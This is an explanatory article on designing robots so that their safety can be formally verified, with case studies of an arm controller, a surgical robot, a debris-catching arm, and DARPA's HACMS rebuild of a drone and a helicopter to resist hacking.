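# Designing robots so that they can be verified

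## Why finished robots are hard to verify, and the argument for designing them differently

Verification means showing that a system meets a stated specification, by proof or exhaustive check where possible and by testing otherwise. Engineers can build a robot, get it working and then try to verify it. Or they can design for verification, which means choosing the robot's structure, programming language, components and physical limits so that someone can later check the specification. In a compromise called retrofit, engineers change only part of an existing system to make its important properties checkable.

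### The vocabulary, on one small robot

A robot cart that carries linen along a hospital corridor might have a laser scanner, a motor, a brake and a controller that controls when it drives and stops. A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do. The cart's specification might include the requirement that it stop at least half a metre short of any obstacle. "Drive carefully" would be too vague a requirement for anyone to check whether the cart had met it.

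An engineer needs a model, which is a simplified mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings, before proving anything about the cart. The model might divide the corridor into a hundred positions, allow the cart four speeds and put one obstacle at any of the hundred positions. That makes 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 states. Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of the model for violations of the specification. If the search finds a violation, the engineer gets the sequence of steps that leads to it. If it finds none, the model satisfies the specification.

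Theorem proving means constructing a proof and having a computer check every step. One proof can cover infinitely many cases, such as every corridor length and every speed up to some limit, but a specialist has traditionally had to guide its construction. Model checking and theorem proving are both formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying, building and checking systems.

The cart's parts can also have their own specifications, in the form of contracts. A contract states what a component guarantees, provided that certain assumptions about its inputs hold. Suppose the scanner reports any obstacle two metres ahead within a tenth of a second, provided the obstacle is at least 20 centimetres tall. The controller orders braking within a tenth of a second of a report. The brake stops the cart within one metre, provided the floor is dry and the speed is at most one metre per second.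 The cart then travels at most 0.1 + 0.1 + 1 = 1.2 metres after the obstacle comes into range, and stops at least 0.8 metres short of it. The half-metre rule therefore follows from the three contracts, without any analysis of the scanner's internal workings.

The conclusion follows only if the obstacle stands still and first appears at least two metres away. Such conditions on the world outside the robot are called environment assumptions. If a nurse steps out of a doorway one metre ahead of the cart, one of these assumptions is false and the calculation no longer applies.

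### What testing leaves open

Running the cart many times in a real corridor can't replace the model, because tests can't prove that the cart has no bugs. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch pioneer of computer science, made this point in 1969: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, quotes him.

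We can quantify this difficulty for rare failures. Suppose a robot completes *n* independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is *p* per trial, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback describe it as very accurate for large *n* in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. A thousand trips by the linen cart without a failure therefore support, at 95% confidence, only the claim that it fails on fewer than about three trips in a thousand.

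In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise, on the same assumptions, to roughly 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's calculation, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

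The difficulty arises only with rare events. Reported injuries ran at 77 per 100 million miles, and a few million miles without an injury would be enough to demonstrate a rate that low. But the failures people most want to rule out tend to be rare.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has now driven such distances, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That total counts all miles driven, not just miles without a death. The company accumulated them by carrying passengers, so they could not have informed the decision to start. The total also combines miles on very different roads. In November 2026 the company paused its freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

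One fair objection to the figure of 275 million miles is that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes complete ignorance about the car, while developers always know something about the car they build. A researcher writing in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* in December 2025 argued that the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence developers could justify beforehand. The researcher added that strong claims are still hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on that earlier confidence. I think this strengthens the case for verification, if anything, because the earlier confidence has to come from something other than miles driven.

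### States that multiply

An exhaustive search of a model avoids the statistical problem because it reaches rare states as surely as common ones, but there can be too many states to search. A robot with twenty interacting parts, each with ten possible states, has up to 10²⁰ joint states. A computer that examined a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years, and each additional part multiplies the total by ten. This growth is known as state explosion. Model checkers can reduce the problem by representing large, regular sets of states compactly, and they have handled models of more than 10²⁰ states where the structure was regular enough. They lose this advantage when parts interact irregularly.

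If engineers can check each of the twenty parts separately against its contract, they face 20 × 10, or 200, local states, plus the task of showing that the contracts fit together. To do this, they must find contracts strong enough to imply the property they want of the whole robot but weak enough for the parts to meet. The parts must also influence one another only in ways that the contracts mention. If the cart's scanner software and its map display write to the same memory, a fault in the display can corrupt a distance reading, and a contract about laser pulses will not cover that. A finished robot whose parts share memory and processor time freely may have no clean boundary at which to write a contract.

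### Continuous motion

The corridor with a hundred positions was a simplification. A real cart moves smoothly, while its software jumps between modes such as "drive", "brake" and "wait". A system that mixes discrete decisions with continuous dynamics is a hybrid system. The basic safety question is whether it can ever reach a forbidden state from any of its permitted initial states, which is known as a reachability problem.

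For hybrid systems in general, this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. This is because continuous quantities can store numbers. A quantity of size 1/2ᵏ can represent the count *k*, so halving it adds one to the count and doubling it subtracts one. Two such counters and a finite set of modes are enough to simulate any computer program. An algorithm that decided reachability for all hybrid systems could therefore also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

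The result applies to hybrid systems as a class, and many individual systems have still been verified. Engineers can often compute a region that certainly contains every state the robot could reach. If the region stays clear of the obstacle, the robot is safe in the model. If it overlaps the obstacle, the check is inconclusive, because the region may include states the robot can't reach. Reachability is also decidable for some restricted classes, such as systems whose only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same rate. A designer who knows this in advance can choose simple dynamics, while someone who receives a finished robot has to work with the dynamics it has.

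### The case for building system and proof together

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) makes the argument most directly. It describes a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that rebuilt vehicles including a drone and a helicopter to resist hacking. The paper reviews eight pieces of verified software, including a compiler, a file system and a web browser, then advises against verifying existing code and gives two reasons.

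Their first reason is that verifiers have to discover the intended properties of existing code before they can prove them. Suppose the linen cart pauses for a third of a second at every doorway. The pause may be a safety measure, a workaround for a slow sensor, or an accident. A verifier who starts after the system is built must work this out from code and documentation, whereas people who develop the proof alongside the system can ask, or already know.

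Their other reason is that programmers make many small choices along the way. Several ways of writing a piece of software usually work equally well, but some are far easier to reason about. Programmers who know they must produce a proof can choose one of those. For the cart, they might write a single loop that reads the scanner, decides and acts, instead of ten tasks that run at the same time.

Two of the eight projects suggest how much structure matters. The code and proof for CompCert, a compiler that translates source code into machine instructions, took three person-years. Those for the seL4 microkernel, the privileged core of an operating system, took thirteen. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards speculate that there are two reasons for the difference. First, correct behavior is easy to specify for a compiler, whose output must behave as the source does, but hard to specify for a kernel.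 Second, a compiler works in a series of independent passes that can be proved separately, while a kernel is not modular by nature.

This evidence comes from experience with different programs, not from an experiment in which two teams built the same system in the two ways and counted the hours. The advice also does little for someone who already owns a fleet of robots and cannot afford to replace them. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards soften it with a second rule, that engineers should not verify all the code. If engineers can isolate the parts on which safety depends, they can leave much of the rest unproved.

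The idea is much older than the programme. Dijkstra and others developed program derivation, in which a programmer starts from a formal specification and transforms it by mathematically sound steps into a program that a computer can run, developing the proof along with the program. When the proof is left until the program is finished, it tends to be long and cumbersome, and if the program contains a subtle error, no amount of effort will prove it correct.

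Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, applied this idea to AI systems. They argued that it should be possible to verify a system's design as well as its underlying software, particularly where guarantees about components combine into guarantees about the whole. They also conceded that researchers lacked a formal way to define and rank the possible designs. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Michael Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to regulation, arguing that engineers should build an autonomous system so that others can inspect, analyse and approve it. The paper builds on earlier work that separates high-level decisions from low-level control, so that each can be handled by a different method. The paper adds a further division of high-level decisions into those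 that follow set rules in normal situations and those that rest on broader principles, such as ethical ones, when an unusual situation may justify breaking a rule.

### The design choices and their price

Six choices recur in designs of this kind. An engineer can apply them singly or together.

| Choice | On the linen cart | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | The map display cannot write to the memory that the brake software uses | The barrier itself needs a proof, and messages across it take time |
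| Simplify | One fixed loop replaces many simultaneous tasks | Fewer features, and slower reactions to some events |
| Restrict | Programmers write the controller in a language with no unbounded loops | Some programs become awkward or impossible to write |
| Separate decisions from control | One program picks the route, another holds the speed | Engineers can no longer tune the two as one, and must check the interface |
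| Generate from the specification | A tool produces the door-crossing logic from the rules about doors | The rules must be complete, and the tool needs a proof or trust |
| Limit physically | The gearing keeps the cart below one metre per second | Slower deliveries |

Passing a message through the verified kernel seL4 took 227 processor cycles, against 206 for a comparable unverified kernel. Code compiled by the verified compiler CompCert ran 7% to 12% slower than code compiled by the widely used compiler gcc at two common settings. CompCert also accepted only a subset of C and did not support concurrency. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards deny that verified code is inherently slow. Programmers usually speed up code by adding special routes for common cases, but each route needs its own proof, so verification teams stop adding them once performance is good enough.

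Labour is the larger expense. A 2006 estimate put the number of formal-methods experts worldwide below 5,000. Weaker guarantees are much easier to obtain. A tool at Facebook could check a typical code change in under ten minutes, but it proved only that two kinds of error were absent.

Making a robot easier to verify can make it less capable. Engineers train a learned controller, usually a neural network, instead of writing it by hand. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between explicit symbolic reasoning and learning as a compromise, since symbolic reasoning is often easier to verify and learning typically scales better. It also warns that engineers who constrain a robot clumsily to get a guarantee may end up with one that is safe only because it is no longer usefully autonomous.

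### A proof concerns a model

However well the designers choose, they prove a statement about a model. Russell and colleagues give its general form: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. If φ is false in the real corridor, the cart may hit someone even though the theorem is still true. The requirements ψ can also be wrong, which is a separate problem and no easier to solve.

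CompCert shows both the limit and the value of such a theorem. John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and by 2011 had reported 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part of the compiler and in the hardware model that the proof assumed was correct. About six processor-years of searching found no errors in the verified middle of the compiler, although every other compiler tested had errors there.

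The assumptions are harder to guarantee for a robot, because floors get wet and brakes wear. One remedy is a run-time monitor, a component that checks during operation whether a stated condition still holds. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that a monitor alone is not enough. It can detect that a vehicle no longer slows as quickly as it should, but someone must decide in advance whether the vehicle should then brake earlier, avoid certain roads or stop altogether, and must verify that response too. Designers often assign the response to a safety controller, a simple, checked controller that takes over when the main one is about to take the robot out of the safe region.

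### How far robotics has taken this up

Very little formal verification of autonomous robots is routine. Azaiez and colleagues narrowed 20,764 search results to 181 papers that applied formal methods to these robots, published between 2007 and 2024, or about ten a year. Of these, 130 used model checking, 18 used theorem proving, and 31 dealt with at least one learned component or similar form of AI. The counts cover only research papers, so they don't directly measure industrial practice, which could be better or worse.

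In a report that grew out of a June 2024 workshop for researchers and industry practitioners, Farrell and colleagues conclude that some of the field's problems already have solutions that are well known in academia but not in regular use. They also reject treating reliability as a late-stage check. Their roadmap places shared terminology and benchmark cases within the next ten years, languages for writing component contracts ten to twenty years away, and broad acceptance by regulators beyond that.

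## Existing robots put through verification, and what had to change

Most robots that anyone might want to verify were designed, programmed and tested before anybody asked for a proof. Researchers have tried to verify some of them afterwards, and have described three of these attempts in detail. The three systems are an arm controller from a NASA robotics system, a surgical robot that keeps a cutting tool inside a permitted region, and an arm for catching dead rocket stages in orbit.

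### An arm controller with hidden connections

Roboticists at the University of Texas at Austin used conventional methods to write OSCAR, C++ software for controlling robot arms. It controls redundant arms, which have more joints than they need to put a hand or tool in a given place. Infinitely many combinations of joint angles give the same hand position, so the software has to pick a good one. Redundancy also means that if one joint's motor fails, the controller can lock that joint and reach the target with the others.

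In 2001 Sharygina, Browne and Kurshan, in *A Formal Object-Oriented Analysis for Software Reliability*, reported an attempt to make OSCAR's control subsystem reliable. They rebuilt the subsystem as an executable model with fifteen basic classes rather than checking the C++ itself. A class bundles data with the operations on that data, and each active class in the model also had a state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. They planned to test the model in simulation, model-check it, and then automatically generate new C++ from it.

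Rebuilding the program exposed flaws before any model checker ran. The original software looked for a good arm configuration by shifting joints slightly, scoring the results and choosing the best. It checked that choice against the joints' limits only afterwards. Sharygina, Browne and Tesar point out in *Development of Verifiable Programs* that every candidate could be impossible. The program would then have to reset all its parameters, which amounted to stopping the robot. The new model tests each joint's angle before it creates a candidate. In their view, flaws like this would have "seriously compromised" any model checking if left in.

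The rebuilt model's state space was still too large to search, even though the model looked modular. Sharygina and colleagues attributed this to a difference between software and hardware. The modules of a chip occupy separate places and exchange signals across fixed connections, so an engineer can check one module alone. Software modules are often separate only in time, because the program enters a function, runs it and leaves. While it runs, the function may alter data anywhere in the program, so an engineer cannot analyse the code that calls it without also analysing the function. In the arm model, classes could read and set one another's variables directly, which made their states depend on one another.

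The remedy was four design rules. In these rules, an event is a message that triggers a step in the receiving class's state machine.

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| A class may change another class's data only by sending it an event | One class altering another's state behind its back |
| Data that several classes share go in a separate class, which the others reach only through events | Two classes affecting each other through a common variable |
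| A component defines every function that it declares | One component changing how another one works |
| A subclass may add behaviour but may not override what it inherits | A new subclass invalidating results already proved about its parent |

Suppose a verifier wants to check the class that represents the arm. Without the rules, any other class could change the arm's data at any moment, so the search would have to include them all. The rules require everything that affects the arm to arrive as an event on a known list, so the verifier can replace the rest of the robot with an artificial environment that sends those events in any order. If the property being checked holds for every sequence of events, it also holds in the real robot, which produces only some of those sequences. If it fails only for sequences that the real robot never produces, the verifier can add an assumption about the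 order of events, but must then check that assumption against the other classes. This method is called reasoning by contract.

Sharygina and colleagues also recommended keeping links between subsystems few, since every link enlarges the artificial environment. The ban on overriding helps when someone later extends the software. For example, OSCAR's users can add new criteria for scoring arm configurations, and results proved about the general class of criteria also hold for the new ones.

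After a further redesign under these rules, the researchers could model-check the unit that moves the arm. Three properties failed:

- The control program eventually terminates.
- If the hand reaches a forbidden position, the program stops before making another move.
- The program keeps running until it has either completed the task or found that no recovery from a fault is possible.

Two errors caused all three failures. One was in fault recovery. When a joint exceeded its limit, the software locked it at the limit and recalculated the other joints to keep the hand in place. If a recalculated joint then exceeded its own limit, the software started another recovery. An earlier draft by Sharygina and colleagues gives the example of an arm with two joints. Joint 1 exceeds its limit, so the software locks it and recalculates joint 2. Joint 2 then exceeds its limit, so the software locks it and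 recalculates joint 1, which exceeds its limit again. Where no valid combination existed, the software repeated this cycle forever. The researchers also found this error with a second model checker, SPIN, using a separate translation of the model.

The other error concerned timing. A class called Checker ordered the hand to move once the arm's status was valid. The design assumed that the arm would always update its status before Checker read it, but when the two ran concurrently, Checker could issue the order based on an out-of-date status. This error is harder to attribute to the original program, because its design assumed that the steps ran in sequence. Sharygina and colleagues nevertheless report that both the original system and the model needed redesign. They added a class to manage recovery, and messages that the arm and Checker use to confirm each update.

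Both errors had escaped the original developers' tests and the simulation of the rebuilt model. The endless recovery occurs only when two joints are near their limits in an unlucky combination, and the stale status occurs only when two processes run in an unlucky order.

The evidence for the design rules is weaker. Sharygina and colleagues call the first model's state space "intractably large" and report that the redesigned one was manageable, but they give no count of states for either. They also simplified the model before checking it by examining only the motion unit, letting the arm move only horizontally, and replacing the calculated positions with arbitrary whole numbers. Any of these steps would shrink the state space. A fair test of the rules would have applied the same simplifications to the first model and compared the two totals. Redesign and simplification together made checking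 possible, but without that comparison the case can't show how much the four rules contributed.

Even after the redesign, Sharygina, Browne and colleagues (2003) successfully model-checked only 22 of the 37 properties they formulated for the system, as they report in *Lessons Learned from Model Checking a NASA Robot Controller*.

### A surgical tool that could slip through a corner

The second robot helps surgeons remove tumours at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the same tool. When the surgeon pushes, the robot senses the force and its controller turns that force into a velocity. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out a safe region with a set of flat boundaries, called virtual fixtures. The tool moves freely well inside the region. In a slow zone near each boundary, the robot resists, gently at first and then firmly, and the tool should stop at the boundary.

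The robot's developers had tested it in a procedure on a cadaver, and the tool stayed within its boundaries. But near a boundary it became sluggish in every direction, even when the surgeon was pulling it away. The developers therefore wrote a new control law that resisted only motion perpendicular to the boundary. Let *v* be the velocity that the surgeon's push would produce, *d* the tool tip's distance from the boundary, *D* the depth of the slow zone, and *n* an arrow of length one pointing from the boundary into the safe region. The corrected velocity is

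*v* − (1 − *d*/*D*)(*v*·*n*)*n*

where *v*·*n* is the speed perpendicular to the boundary. At the outer edge of the slow zone *d* equals *D*, and the correction is zero. At the boundary *d* is zero, and the correction removes all the perpendicular motion, so the tool can only slide along. With several boundaries, the controller applied the corrections one after another.

In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (2013), Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues set out to prove that a tool starting in the safe region would always stay there. They used a logic for hybrid systems that covers program steps and differential equations together. They first proved safety for a single boundary in two dimensions with a controller that reacted instantly.

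The theorem was correct, but its assumption about reaction time was false. An attempt to cover any number of boundaries exposed the mistake, because the model would have needed a program loop that ran in full at every instant, which the logic cannot express. A real controller senses, calculates and acts in cycles, and on this robot a cycle could last 18.2 milliseconds, during which the tool keeps moving. If the slow zone were one millimetre deep, for example, a tool travelling at 55 millimetres per second would cross it within one cycle, before the controller could respond. Whether this could happen on the actual robot depended on the depth of the zone and the tool's top speed.

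Kouskoulas and colleagues therefore redesigned the law to predict the tip's path over the coming cycle. They proved the new version safe for one boundary. The proof failed when there were several boundaries, and the attempt produced a counterexample.

The problem arises where two boundaries meet at a sharp angle. If they meet at 60 degrees and the surgeon pushes the tip straight into the corner at 10 millimetres per second, the tip approaches each boundary at 5 millimetres per second. The controller first removes the motion towards boundary A. Because the two boundaries partly face each other, this correction increases the tip's speed towards boundary B to 7.5 millimetres per second. The controller then removes the motion towards B, which sends the tip back towards A at 3.75 millimetres per second. The controller makes no further correction, so the tip crosses A.

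The developers had noticed that their calculation behaved irregularly at acute angles, but did not know whether this mattered in practice. The proof attempt showed that it was a fault in the algorithm. A change meant to make the tool easier to use had introduced the fault. The cadaver experiment's good results came from the older, sluggish control law, so they don't show that testing had missed the fault.

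The replacement algorithm multiplies the whole velocity by a factor *k* between 0 and 1, instead of subtracting part of it. The tip starts each cycle on the safe side of every boundary. Lowering *k* shortens the tip's path from that starting point, so it can't make the tip cross a boundary that the longer path didn't cross. The controller can therefore handle the boundaries one at a time, lowering *k* where necessary, without causing the tip to cross any it has already handled.

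To find *k*, the controller predicts the tip's distance from a boundary after time *t*:

*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ + *kG*(*ft* + ½*f*′*t*²)

Here *d*₀ is the distance at the start of the cycle, *G* converts force into speed, *f* is the surgeon's force perpendicular to the boundary, and *f*′ is its rate of change. If the tip would end the cycle beyond the boundary, the controller sets *k* so that the final distance is zero. For a tip that starts 0.5 millimetres away and would travel 0.8 millimetres towards the boundary, *k* is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Separate cases cover a tip that would cross the boundary and turn back before the cycle ended.

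The safety calculation has seven cases, the force feedback has ten, and a final comparison of their results has two possible outcomes, so the proof splits into 7 × 10 × 2 = 140 main branches. Kouskoulas and colleagues wrote a script to guide the proof, and the tool KeYmaeraD checked all 156,024 steps in 70 minutes on a laptop. The theorem covers any finite number of flat boundaries, at any position and angle in three dimensions. Model checkers for hybrid systems could have handled only a fixed number of boundaries, so someone would have had to repeat the check if a surgeon wanted to add another.

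Making the algorithm safe took away some of the surgeon's freedom of movement. The tool still moves freely away from a boundary, but a single factor slows both forward and sideways motion, so a surgeon who presses at an angle against a boundary will feel the tool stick where the earlier law would have let it slide. Kouskoulas and colleagues did not report a trial of the new algorithm with surgeons.

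*Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013), a companion article for engineers, works through a simplified version with one boundary. It describes such a proof as far more comprehensive than testing because it covers all possible inputs, but these are only the inputs of the model. The model treats *G* as a constant, although on the real robot it varies with the force. It also assumes that the surgeon's force changes at a steady rate within each cycle and that the robot's readings of force and position are exact.

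The theorem concerns the algorithm, so the program that implements it could still contain bugs. The slides *Towards Zero Defect Surgical Robot Systems* cover related work on code from a software library for surgical robots. The researchers found flaws in how components exchanged data while running at the same time, redesigned the exchange and proved the new version correct.

### An arm for catching dead rockets

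The third robot is a spacecraft's arm for removing debris from orbit. It grips the engine nozzle of a spent rocket stage and pulls the stage closer. A depth camera produces a point cloud, which is a set of points on the surfaces in view. The software discards the background, thins out and cleans the remaining points, groups them into smooth patches, calculates a possible grasp for each patch and picks the best one.

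This system was almost complete when Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) set out to verify all of it in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*. They had identified three requirements in earlier work on the grasping software alone. This time they diagrammed the entire system, including the camera, arm, gripper and software components. They derived 20 requirements from two general aims, which were to grasp the target at the best point and to avoid colliding with it. They wrote the requirements in a restricted form of English that FRET, a NASA tool, translates into logic. For example, "The point cloud shall not be empty" becomes the condition that its length is greater than zero.

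One piece of Python code had both cleaned the image and chosen the grasp. The diagram also led them to split it in two, so that each half could have its own requirements.

They then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. A programmer states what must be true before and after each procedure runs, and the prover tries to show that the code guarantees it. Dafny automatically proved every property the researchers specified. It proved that the cleaned point cloud is never empty and never larger than the original, that the selected grasp has the best angle score among the calculated candidates, and that the software raises a flag if no grasp exists.

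Dafny can't read Python, though, so these results apply to a translation that the researchers made by hand. They wrote simplified substitutes for library functions that the original program called but Dafny lacks. One substitute removes points that are too far away. To prove that the cloud never ends up empty, they made this substitute return the original cloud whenever the filter would have removed every point. The proof is sound for the substitute, but it doesn't show that the Python library behaves the same way.

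Farrell and colleagues checked eight requirements with run-time monitors, including several about physical behaviour that a proof about the software could not verify. Each monitor is a small state machine generated from a requirement. One checks that the arm grips the target at the chosen point. The rule counts as satisfied until the gripper closes. The next message must then show that the gripper is near the chosen point, or the monitor records a permanent violation. The monitors worked from log files after each run, so they could not have intervened.

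The researchers ran the capture in a simulator and on a laboratory testbed, where a second robot arm held the target and imitated its weightless motion. The simulated robot met all the monitored requirements. The physical robot at first violated two of them:

- The arm was supposed to pull the target between 0.3 and 0.5 metres. (The discussion in the paper gives centimetres, but its list of requirements gives metres.) The real arm's safety mode stopped it short of that.
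- The gripper was supposed to apply a force of 180 newtons. That turned out to be the most the real gripper could produce, and it did not always get there.

In both cases Farrell and colleagues changed the requirement rather than the robot. They lowered the minimum pull to 0.2 metres and accepted any force from 100 to 180 newtons. The new force range came from experiments, which is a reasonable basis. But a robot can meet a specification that was adjusted to fit what it already does and still not be good enough for its mission. A team that started from the mission would have asked how much force it takes to hold a rocket stage, then bought a gripper to match.

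To test the monitors, the researchers introduced one fault, a grip of only 40 newtons, and the target slipped out of the gripper during the pull. About 134 seconds after the grasp, the monitors for grip force and pulling distance both recorded violations. This confirms that the monitors can recognise a failure of the kind they were written for, but one fault is too small a test to show how many others they would catch.

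Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. The most important is that the target must be motionless before the arm touches it. The researchers met this requirement by giving the target no initial velocity. In orbit, the spacecraft would first have to match the debris's rotation, and they acknowledge that a deployed system would need a way to confirm this match.

### What late checking found, and what it cost

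Late verification can find serious faults, such as an arm controller that never stops trying to recover and a surgical tool that leaves its permitted region. Farrell and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which researchers compared several formal tools with ordinary testing on the flight software of a planetary rover. Each formal tool was better than testing at locating concurrency errors, which include OSCAR's stale arm status.

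These successes may give too favourable a picture. In all three cases the researchers were developing or demonstrating a method, and a team that gave up on a robot it could not verify would have had less reason to publish.

The effort involved is harder to establish because none of the teams reported their hours, but the changes they made give a rough idea. Sharygina and colleagues rewrote a whole control subsystem as a model, reorganised the model so that they could check it, and then corrected it. They could then generate the final C++ from the design they had checked. Kouskoulas and colleagues ended up with a different control law. Farrell and colleagues changed the least, splitting one component and relaxing two requirements, but their proofs apply to a hand-made copy of the software. So a team that leaves the original code in place has less to redesign, but there is a wider gap between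 what it has proved and what the robot runs.

Farrell and colleagues conclude that it would have been better to design the system with verification in mind. They say they did not do all the verification first because nobody had built a grasping system quite like theirs, and they needed a working version to examine before they could write detailed requirements for its components. They used the robot to find cases that broke the requirements, and then improved the requirements. The argument that proof and system should grow together rests partly on the difficulty of working out afterwards what a program was meant to do, but the developers of a new kind of robot may not know that beforehand either. A sensible compromise would be to build a prototype to learn what to specify, and then design the final version for verification.

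Farrell and colleagues credit their system's modularity for making late verification manageable, and expect modularity to decide whether the approach works on more complex robots. Their 2026 workshop report again names it as central. OSCAR shows that modularity needs a strict definition. Its first model was divided into classes but was still impossible to check, because the classes could access one another's data. The debris robot's components communicated by passing messages through the Robot Operating System, a standard framework, so the monitors could simply intercept those messages. When deciding whether an existing robot is worth verifying, it therefore helps to check early whether its parts affect one another only through channels that an engineer can list. If they don't, the owner has to either redesign the robot as extensively as OSCAR was redesigned or settle for isolating the safety-critical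 parts.

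## A drone and a helicopter rebuilt to resist attack

From 2012 to 2017 DARPA ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Its researchers rebuilt the software of a hobby drone and an unmanned helicopter so that they could prove some of its security properties. Professional attackers tried to break into both aircraft before the work began and after each phase. Nobody tested the arm controller, the surgical tool or the debris catcher this way.

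### The aircraft and the attackers

The aircraft team brought together Boeing, the avionics company Rockwell Collins, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota, and Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind the seL4 microkernel. The team had 18 million dollars for four and a half years, according to *SMACCM*, Trustworthy Systems' account of the project. Another team rebuilt ground vehicles, including a heavy army transporter.

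The drone was a small quadcopter whose open-source software every researcher in the programme could study and change. The helicopter was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, which is 32 feet long and can fly with or without a pilot aboard. Only people connected with Boeing could work on it, so the researchers developed their tools on the drone and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

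The attackers, known as the Red Team, were Draper, AIS and the University of Oxford, according to a talk by Galois (2013). They had the design documents and all the source code, but could not touch the aircraft. Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can use them against many vehicles at once. They also assumed that the hardware was correct.

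The Red Team spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. While the drone was flying, the team connected to it, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone themselves. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team got into the helicopter in less than an hour, through configuration and memory errors involving third-party components. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018), they could then have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

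Before redesigning anything, Cofer and colleagues had to decide what "secure" meant. They assumed that an authorised operator may order anything, even a crash, because designers can't know in advance what a military commander might legitimately want. The specification therefore doesn't cover an attacker who steals an operator's identity. They also assumed that anyone can jam a radio, so no design can guarantee that a command arrives. The remaining requirements were narrow enough to check. For example, the aircraft must execute only well-formed commands from the ground station, and must switch to a planned behaviour if it loses the link.

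### Phase one: a language without memory errors

The drone's original software was a single large program with no real-time operating system and no security. The researchers moved it to a slightly more powerful processor and began to replace the software piece by piece.

Programmers usually write software like this in C or C++, which do little to stop a program from writing to the wrong place in memory. Suppose a drone sets aside 16 bytes for the name of a waypoint and receives a message with a 40-byte name. A C program that doesn't check the length copies all 40 bytes, and the last 24 overwrite whatever is stored next in memory. An attacker who chooses those bytes well can take control of the program.

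Galois designed a language called Ivory to prevent such errors. Its arrays have fixed lengths. It has no arithmetic on memory addresses, no empty pointers, and no way to request heap memory while the program runs. When a programmer converts one type of number into another, either every value must fit or the programmer must supply a default for those that don't. Ivory is also not Turing-complete, which means it cannot express every possible computation. Pike, who worked on the autopilot at Galois, gives using such languages as the first of five pieces of advice in *Hints for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical System Design* (2016).

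These restrictions are less inconvenient than one might expect, because Ivory is embedded in Haskell, a full programming language that can generate Ivory code. For instance, the programmers described the drone's position-and-motion filter in terms of linear algebra, and Haskell generated the detailed steps, which the Ivory compiler then translated into C. Hickey, Pike and colleagues report in *Building Embedded Systems with Embedded DSLs* that the autopilot took less than two engineer-years to develop, and that its 10,000 lines in Galois's languages compiled to about 50,000 lines of C.

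Ivory rules out memory errors, but it doesn't ensure that a program calculates the right thing. If a programmer puts a minus sign where a plus sign belongs in a steering formula, the program will still compile.

### Contracts for the whole aircraft

The researchers also wrote a model of the drone's architecture. It listed the components, the connections between them and the timing of each task, but left out the code inside the components. They attached a contract to each component, then used a tool called AGREE to try to prove the contract of the whole from the contracts of its parts, one level at a time. When a proof failed, AGREE produced a counterexample.

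Several ground stations can share control of Boeing's helicopter. One might have authority over only the camera, while another may also set waypoints. The team used AGREE to verify that the helicopter would not act on a message from a station without the necessary authority. Engineers using AGREE have to establish separately that the smallest components meet their contracts, by model checking or sometimes only by testing, so a proof about the whole system can depend on test results.

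Another tool used the architecture model to generate the operating-system settings and the code that connects the components. This keeps the aircraft's software consistent with the model as engineers make changes, provided that the tool works correctly. Cofer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify most of it.

At the end of the first phase, the team had proved three properties of the drone's software as a whole:

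- It is free of memory errors.
- It discards every message that is malformed or not authenticated.
- If a well-formed, authenticated message reaches the drone, the motor controller eventually acts on it.

The third property sets no deadline, and it covers only messages that arrive, so jamming doesn't violate it. None of the three properties covers how well the drone flies, so a drone could satisfy them all and still hit a tree.

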